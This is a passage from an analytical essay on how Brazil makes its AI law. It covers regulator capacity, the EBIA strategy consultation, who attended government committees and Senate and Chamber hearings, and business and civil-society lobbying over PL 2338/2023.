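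But a light law also needs enforcement. Under PL 21/2020, someone would still have had to find out what a system did, and much of the cost would have fallen on victims, who are least able to pay.

Some parts of the present bill depend on the regulator much more than others. A judge can reverse the burden of proof without the ANPD. Prosecutors and consumer bodies can pursue some violations themselves, and they acted jointly with the ANPD over Grok. But checking impact assessments, reclassifying systems and writing the detailed rules all require specialists. The licensing that CTS-FGV proposed in 2020 would have required the most specialists.

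Staying close to the European model could save the ANPD some work. A company that sells the same hiring software in Germany and Brazil will have to write technical documentation for the EU anyway, and the agency could ask to see it. This would not help the agency with a nudify site that ignores both EU and Brazilian law.

On balance, the evidence supports the money and named enforcement bodies that Belli and colleagues asked for more than it supports a weaker law. It also suggests phasing in the law, starting with bans and individual rights and adding the duties that depend on guidance later. Time alone will not be enough. The LGPD took three years to go from adoption to full entry into force, and the ANPD existed for only the last nine months of that period.

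## Who takes part in making Brazil's AI rules

Belli and colleagues thought Brazil's government had asked for plenty of advice on AI but used little of it in making its weak rules. This is the core of their "anti-Collingridge" charge, named after David Collingridge, a British scholar who in 1980 described the dilemma of regulating too early or too late. With facial recognition, for example, nobody knows before a city installs the cameras how often the software will send police after the wrong person. Ten years later there is plenty of evidence, but the police have built their routines around the system and the supplier has a long contract.

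Light rules can be a reasonable response to ignorance, since a government can tighten them as it learns. The charge against Brazil therefore depends on whether useful information was already available. Belli and colleagues argue that it was. They point to the science ministry's consultation on the EBIA and to a committee that could have advised Congress. (Their other evidence is the conflict between PL 21/2020 and existing law.)

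### The consultation on the AI strategy

The ministry, in partnership with UNESCO, hired experts to write questions on nine themes, from legislation to public security. Companies, academics and campaigners posted 908 contributions on a government website and sent 12 more directly to the ministry. The resulting EBIA listed 73 actions but set no budget for them and put nobody in charge of most of them.

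*Artificial Intelligence in Brazil still needs a strategy*, the short version of Gaspar and Curzi de Mendonça's 2021 report, gives examples of what the ministry left out. In one action, the ministry proposed to encourage transparency and respect for human rights in AI systems but did not say how. Brasscom, a technology industry association, had pointed it to Singapore's AI framework, which turns principles into good practices. Data Privacy Brasil had suggested the Toronto Declaration of 2018, which also lists more detailed measures.

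Public security is a more troubling case, because the ministry made little use of a study it cited. The Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian research organisation, had found that video surveillance did little to reduce crime, a finding the strategy did not make clear. The strategy warned that facial recognition could discriminate, but still supported using it and left the safeguards to unnamed "regulatory bodies".

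The federal government had made more definite plans before. It had created governance bodies for its digital transformation and Internet of Things policies, and its digital transformation strategy had measurable targets for every theme.

An IBM director quoted in Demarest's *Estrategia Brasileira para IA e um passo importante* (2021) admitted that the ministry could have structured the EBIA better, but thought it contained what it needed. Belli and colleagues did not trace how many of the 920 contributions changed the text. They judged from the vague result and a few good examples that the ministry made little use of them. They are probably right, but their claim would be much easier to check if the ministry had published a reply to the contributions.

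The ministry began revising the strategy in December 2023, according to Cetic.br. In July 2024 the government announced a new AI plan with R$23 billion in funding over four years, which addresses at least the complaint about money.

### Who attended the strategy's committee

After publishing the EBIA, the ministry set up a Governance Committee to decide how to carry it out. The members came from the ministry, from a network of AI companies and research institutes, and from "invited institutions". Belli and colleagues studied the attendance records of the committee's first four meetings, which began in May 2021.

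Belli and colleagues sorted the participants by the interests they represented rather than by legal form. The National Confederation of Industry (CNI), for example, is legally a non-profit, like a human rights group, so a count by legal form would put both under civil society. Because the CNI exists to represent industry, they counted it as a business association. They put non-profits that manage public funds in a separate category because these groups' interests overlap with the government's.

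At the first meeting, 34 people (42%) came from government and 20 (24.7%) from business associations. Classified by legal form, those 20 would have counted as civil society and seemed to represent the public. Some institutions sent several people, so Belli and colleagues also counted each institution once, which gave 34.8% for government and 26.1% for business associations. Together, the two groups were a majority by either count, and the pattern continued at later meetings.

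The ministry did not explain why it had invited these institutions, and the meetings seem to have been closed. Belli and colleagues wrote to the contact address in the first meeting's record to ask for access and got no reply. One unanswered email is weak evidence, but neither the committee's bylaws nor the ministry's AI web page described any way for the public to take part. The records of later meetings are also less informative than the first because they list considerably more participants without an affiliation.

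The ANPD did not appear until the fourth meeting, even though many of the most sensitive uses of AI involve personal data. It was also missing from the committee's working group on legislation, regulation and ethics. The committee's 2021 activity report mentioned the ANPD only as a body that needed to be invited. The ANPD had a few dozen staff at the time, so it may not have pushed hard for a seat.

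That working group had 35 listed members, including Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and the CNI. Transparência Brasil, which campaigns for open government, was the only obvious advocacy group. Belli and colleagues thought the working group could have collected comments on the AI bills in Congress. Instead, by December 2021 it had met twice, looked into ethical certification schemes and listed projects in other countries.

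Attendance figures don't measure influence. A delegate may say nothing in a meeting, and a company that never attends may have direct access to a minister. The committee also produced so little that controlling it may not have been worthwhile. Belli and colleagues say only that the imbalance "might" give the committee a skewed view, and they leave its causes to other research. Some business presence was natural on a committee meant to promote innovation. The evidence that the committee was secretive and wasted an opportunity is stronger than the evidence that businesses controlled it.

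Belli and colleagues took as their standard Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br, which brings together government, business, civil society and academics. The groups outside government elect their own representatives to CGI.br, whereas the ministry chose the EBIA committee's guests. Belli and colleagues also praised the open consultations that produced the Marco Civil da Internet, a 2014 law on internet users' rights. They had a stake in this example, since CTS-FGV had started that process and run it with CGI.br and the Ministry of Justice. But it shows that Brazil already had a working method, and CGI.br was itself a member of the EBIA working group.

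### The commission of jurists

Belli and colleagues called it "commendable" that the Senate set up a commission in 2022 to draft a replacement for PL 21/2020, and said the commission had done its best to consult a diverse set of speakers. But they suspected that it was trying to make up for its own composition, since all its members were lawyers and none was Black.

The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* reports that the commission held public hearings, invited specialists from several fields and accepted written proposals, but was criticized for its lack of regional diversity. The jurists on the commission decided what went into the draft. For example, they discussed a complete ban on facial recognition for public security in public spaces, but chose a moratorium until Congress passed a specific law.

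Still, the anti-Collingridge charge does not fit this draft well. The commission gathered a good deal of information and proposed much stronger rules than PL 21/2020. Its draft also included public participation in decisions about public-sector AI.

The center is wrong to say that the Chamber passed PL 21/2020 without public hearings. At one hearing in July 2021, Italo Nogueira of Assespro, an association of IT companies, asked deputies to widen the debate and not to rush the vote. He also wanted fewer penalties and much more support for AI development. So at least part of the industry thought the process was too hasty, even though a light law suited these companies.

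### Pressure on the Senate text

In interview remarks quoted in *Brazilian Civil Society’s Long Fight for Human Rights in AI Governance*, a case study by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, Curzi says that industry strongly favoured PL 21/2020, which would have let companies regulate themselves, and that civil society and academics pushed back. She says that big technology companies, especially Microsoft, have lobbied on PL 2338/2023, as have AI firms and business associations, particularly those linked to agribusiness. Her wording is a little unclear, but she seems to mean that these groups want to remove some of the bill's due process rules. She does not assess the bill as a whole in these remarks.

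She also explains that access is unequal because the government agencies are in Brasília, while most campaign groups are in Rio, São Paulo or the Northeast and struggle to pay for lawyers and constant travel. Companies can afford to visit all the time, meet regulators in private and build relationships with them, which an attendance list would not show.

Civil society has still had some success. Coalizão Direitos na Rede sent proposals to the commission of jurists, organised petitions, wrote to lawmakers and met members of Congress. CIVICUS credits this pressure with persuading the Senate to hold hearings on a replacement for PL 21/2020. This is plausible, but Nogueira's request suggests that campaigners were not the only ones asking for more debate.

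Business pressure was strongest in late 2024. The researchers Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, writing in Brasil de Fato that November, blamed technology companies, the CNI and right-wing politicians for a failed attempt to vote on Senator Eduardo Gomes's report. Senators and ministries then negotiated a new text. According to Valente and Martins, the federal government had quietly supported the bill but began pushing for weaker rules once its economic and industry ministries joined the talks.

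The new text allowed lighter duties for more kinds of project, including those that serve industrial policy or the "public interest", and removed most of the protections for workers. But an attempt to close the list of high-risk uses failed, so regulators could still add to it. Valente and Martins wrote an opinion piece, and they belong to a group that campaigns for communication rights. The concrete changes they list are better evidence than their account of who persuaded whom.

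In *A construção da governança algorítmica no Brasil*, Ana Luíza de Oliveira Gomes (2026) analysed the transcripts of 14 of the hearings held by the Senate's temporary committee. Of the 104 participants, 89 were outside guests. Only 26.9% of participants were women, and five people (4.8%) represented Indigenous people, Black people, workers or artists. Gomes concludes that experts and institutions dominated the process and that the result lacks democratic legitimacy.

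She also used software to group passages by their vocabulary. About 33% of the material concerned governance and risks, 35.5% concerned innovation and Brazil's place in the world, and much of the rest was formalities. The hearings therefore covered both sides of the argument about equally, but companies still won important changes in the negotiations.

### The Chamber's hearings in 2025

The Chamber's special committee held twelve sessions between May and September 2025 and used the first only to settle its work plan. Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025) studied the other eleven for Data Privacy Brasil in *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*. (This is Eduardo Mendonça, not Yasmin Curzi de Mendonça.) They followed the sessions, checked most of their notes against official records and assigned each speaker to a sector by the affiliation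 on the participant list.

They then calculated each sector's share of the speakers at each session and averaged those shares across sessions, so a speaker at a session of five counts for more than one at a session of eight. The table also shows a simple count from their session lists, and the same count after a correction explained below.

| Sector | Published average | Speakers (approx.) | Speakers after correction |
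|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 33.1% | 24 | 27 |
| Government | 27.7% | 21 | 21 |
| Civil society | 21.6% | 14 | 11 |
| Academic and technical | 15% | 13 | 13 |

The published averages add up to only 97.4%. The 15% for academics looks like an error, because the session figures give 17.6%, which would bring the total to 100%. The correction does not change the order of the sectors.

How speakers are classified matters more. Rodrigues and colleagues say they counted non-profits made up only of industry members as business, much as Belli and colleagues had. But their civil society group includes the record companies' association Pró-Música Brasil, the book publishers' union SNEL, and Conexis, a telecoms association that they list elsewhere as business. Moving these three to business gives it 27 of about 72 speakers and leaves civil society with 11. Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledge that the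 boundary is disputed, and a stricter reader might move others too.

Each group's share of speakers also varied by session, which the averages don't show. Civil society had four of the five speakers at one session on copyright, but none at the session on competitiveness, at either session on infrastructure, or at the second session on public services. Officials made up more than half the speakers on how to govern AI. The ANPD was among them, which was an improvement on the early EBIA committee.

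Data Privacy Brasil campaigns on the bill, and its co-director Bruno Bioni spoke at the first session with outside guests. Even so, Rodrigues and colleagues are generous to the Chamber. They criticise the dominance of business but praise the committee for publishing recordings and transcripts, which the EBIA committee never did. They also found proposals that the Senate had barely discussed, such as separate rules for general AI models and for the products built on them, and ethics committees for AI in health care.

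Only the rapporteur's text can show whether the committee listened to the speakers at its hearings. After the hearings, the committee moved on to regional seminars about successful uses of AI in Brazil. These seminars seem more likely to attract people with a product to show than people harmed by an AI system.

### The cost of consulting widely

There are reasonable arguments against this much consultation. The Chamber passed PL 21/2020 nineteen months after its introduction, while PL 2338/2023 has been in Congress for three and a half years without becoming law. Meanwhile, companies have to plan without knowing what their duties will be. Consultation can also dilute a bill, as each group asks for its own exception or adds a subject. Copyright alone took up two of the Chamber's eleven sessions with outside speakers.

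But the fast bill never became law either, partly because so many people objected to it. Hearings also don't explain most of the recent delay. The Chamber finished its hearings in September 2025, and the postponements of 2026 had more to do with the unfinished report, relations between the two houses and the elections. Negotiations after the Senate's hearings diluted the rules by cutting worker protection and widening the exceptions, and business groups had asked for weaker rules.

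If Curzi is right about access to Brasília, each extra month of consultation puts campaigners at a disadvantage to people who can afford to stay there. Belli and colleagues asked for more public hearings and a high-level expert group with members from different sectors. Both would help, but deputies could also disclose their meetings with lobbyists and explain in writing why they accepted or rejected the main proposals. The public could then see whose arguments had changed the text.

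This would be especially useful now because Motta wants a deal with the Senate before the Chamber votes. If the two houses settle the text that way, much of the final bargaining will probably happen in private, more than a year after the last public hearing in the Chamber's 2025 series.
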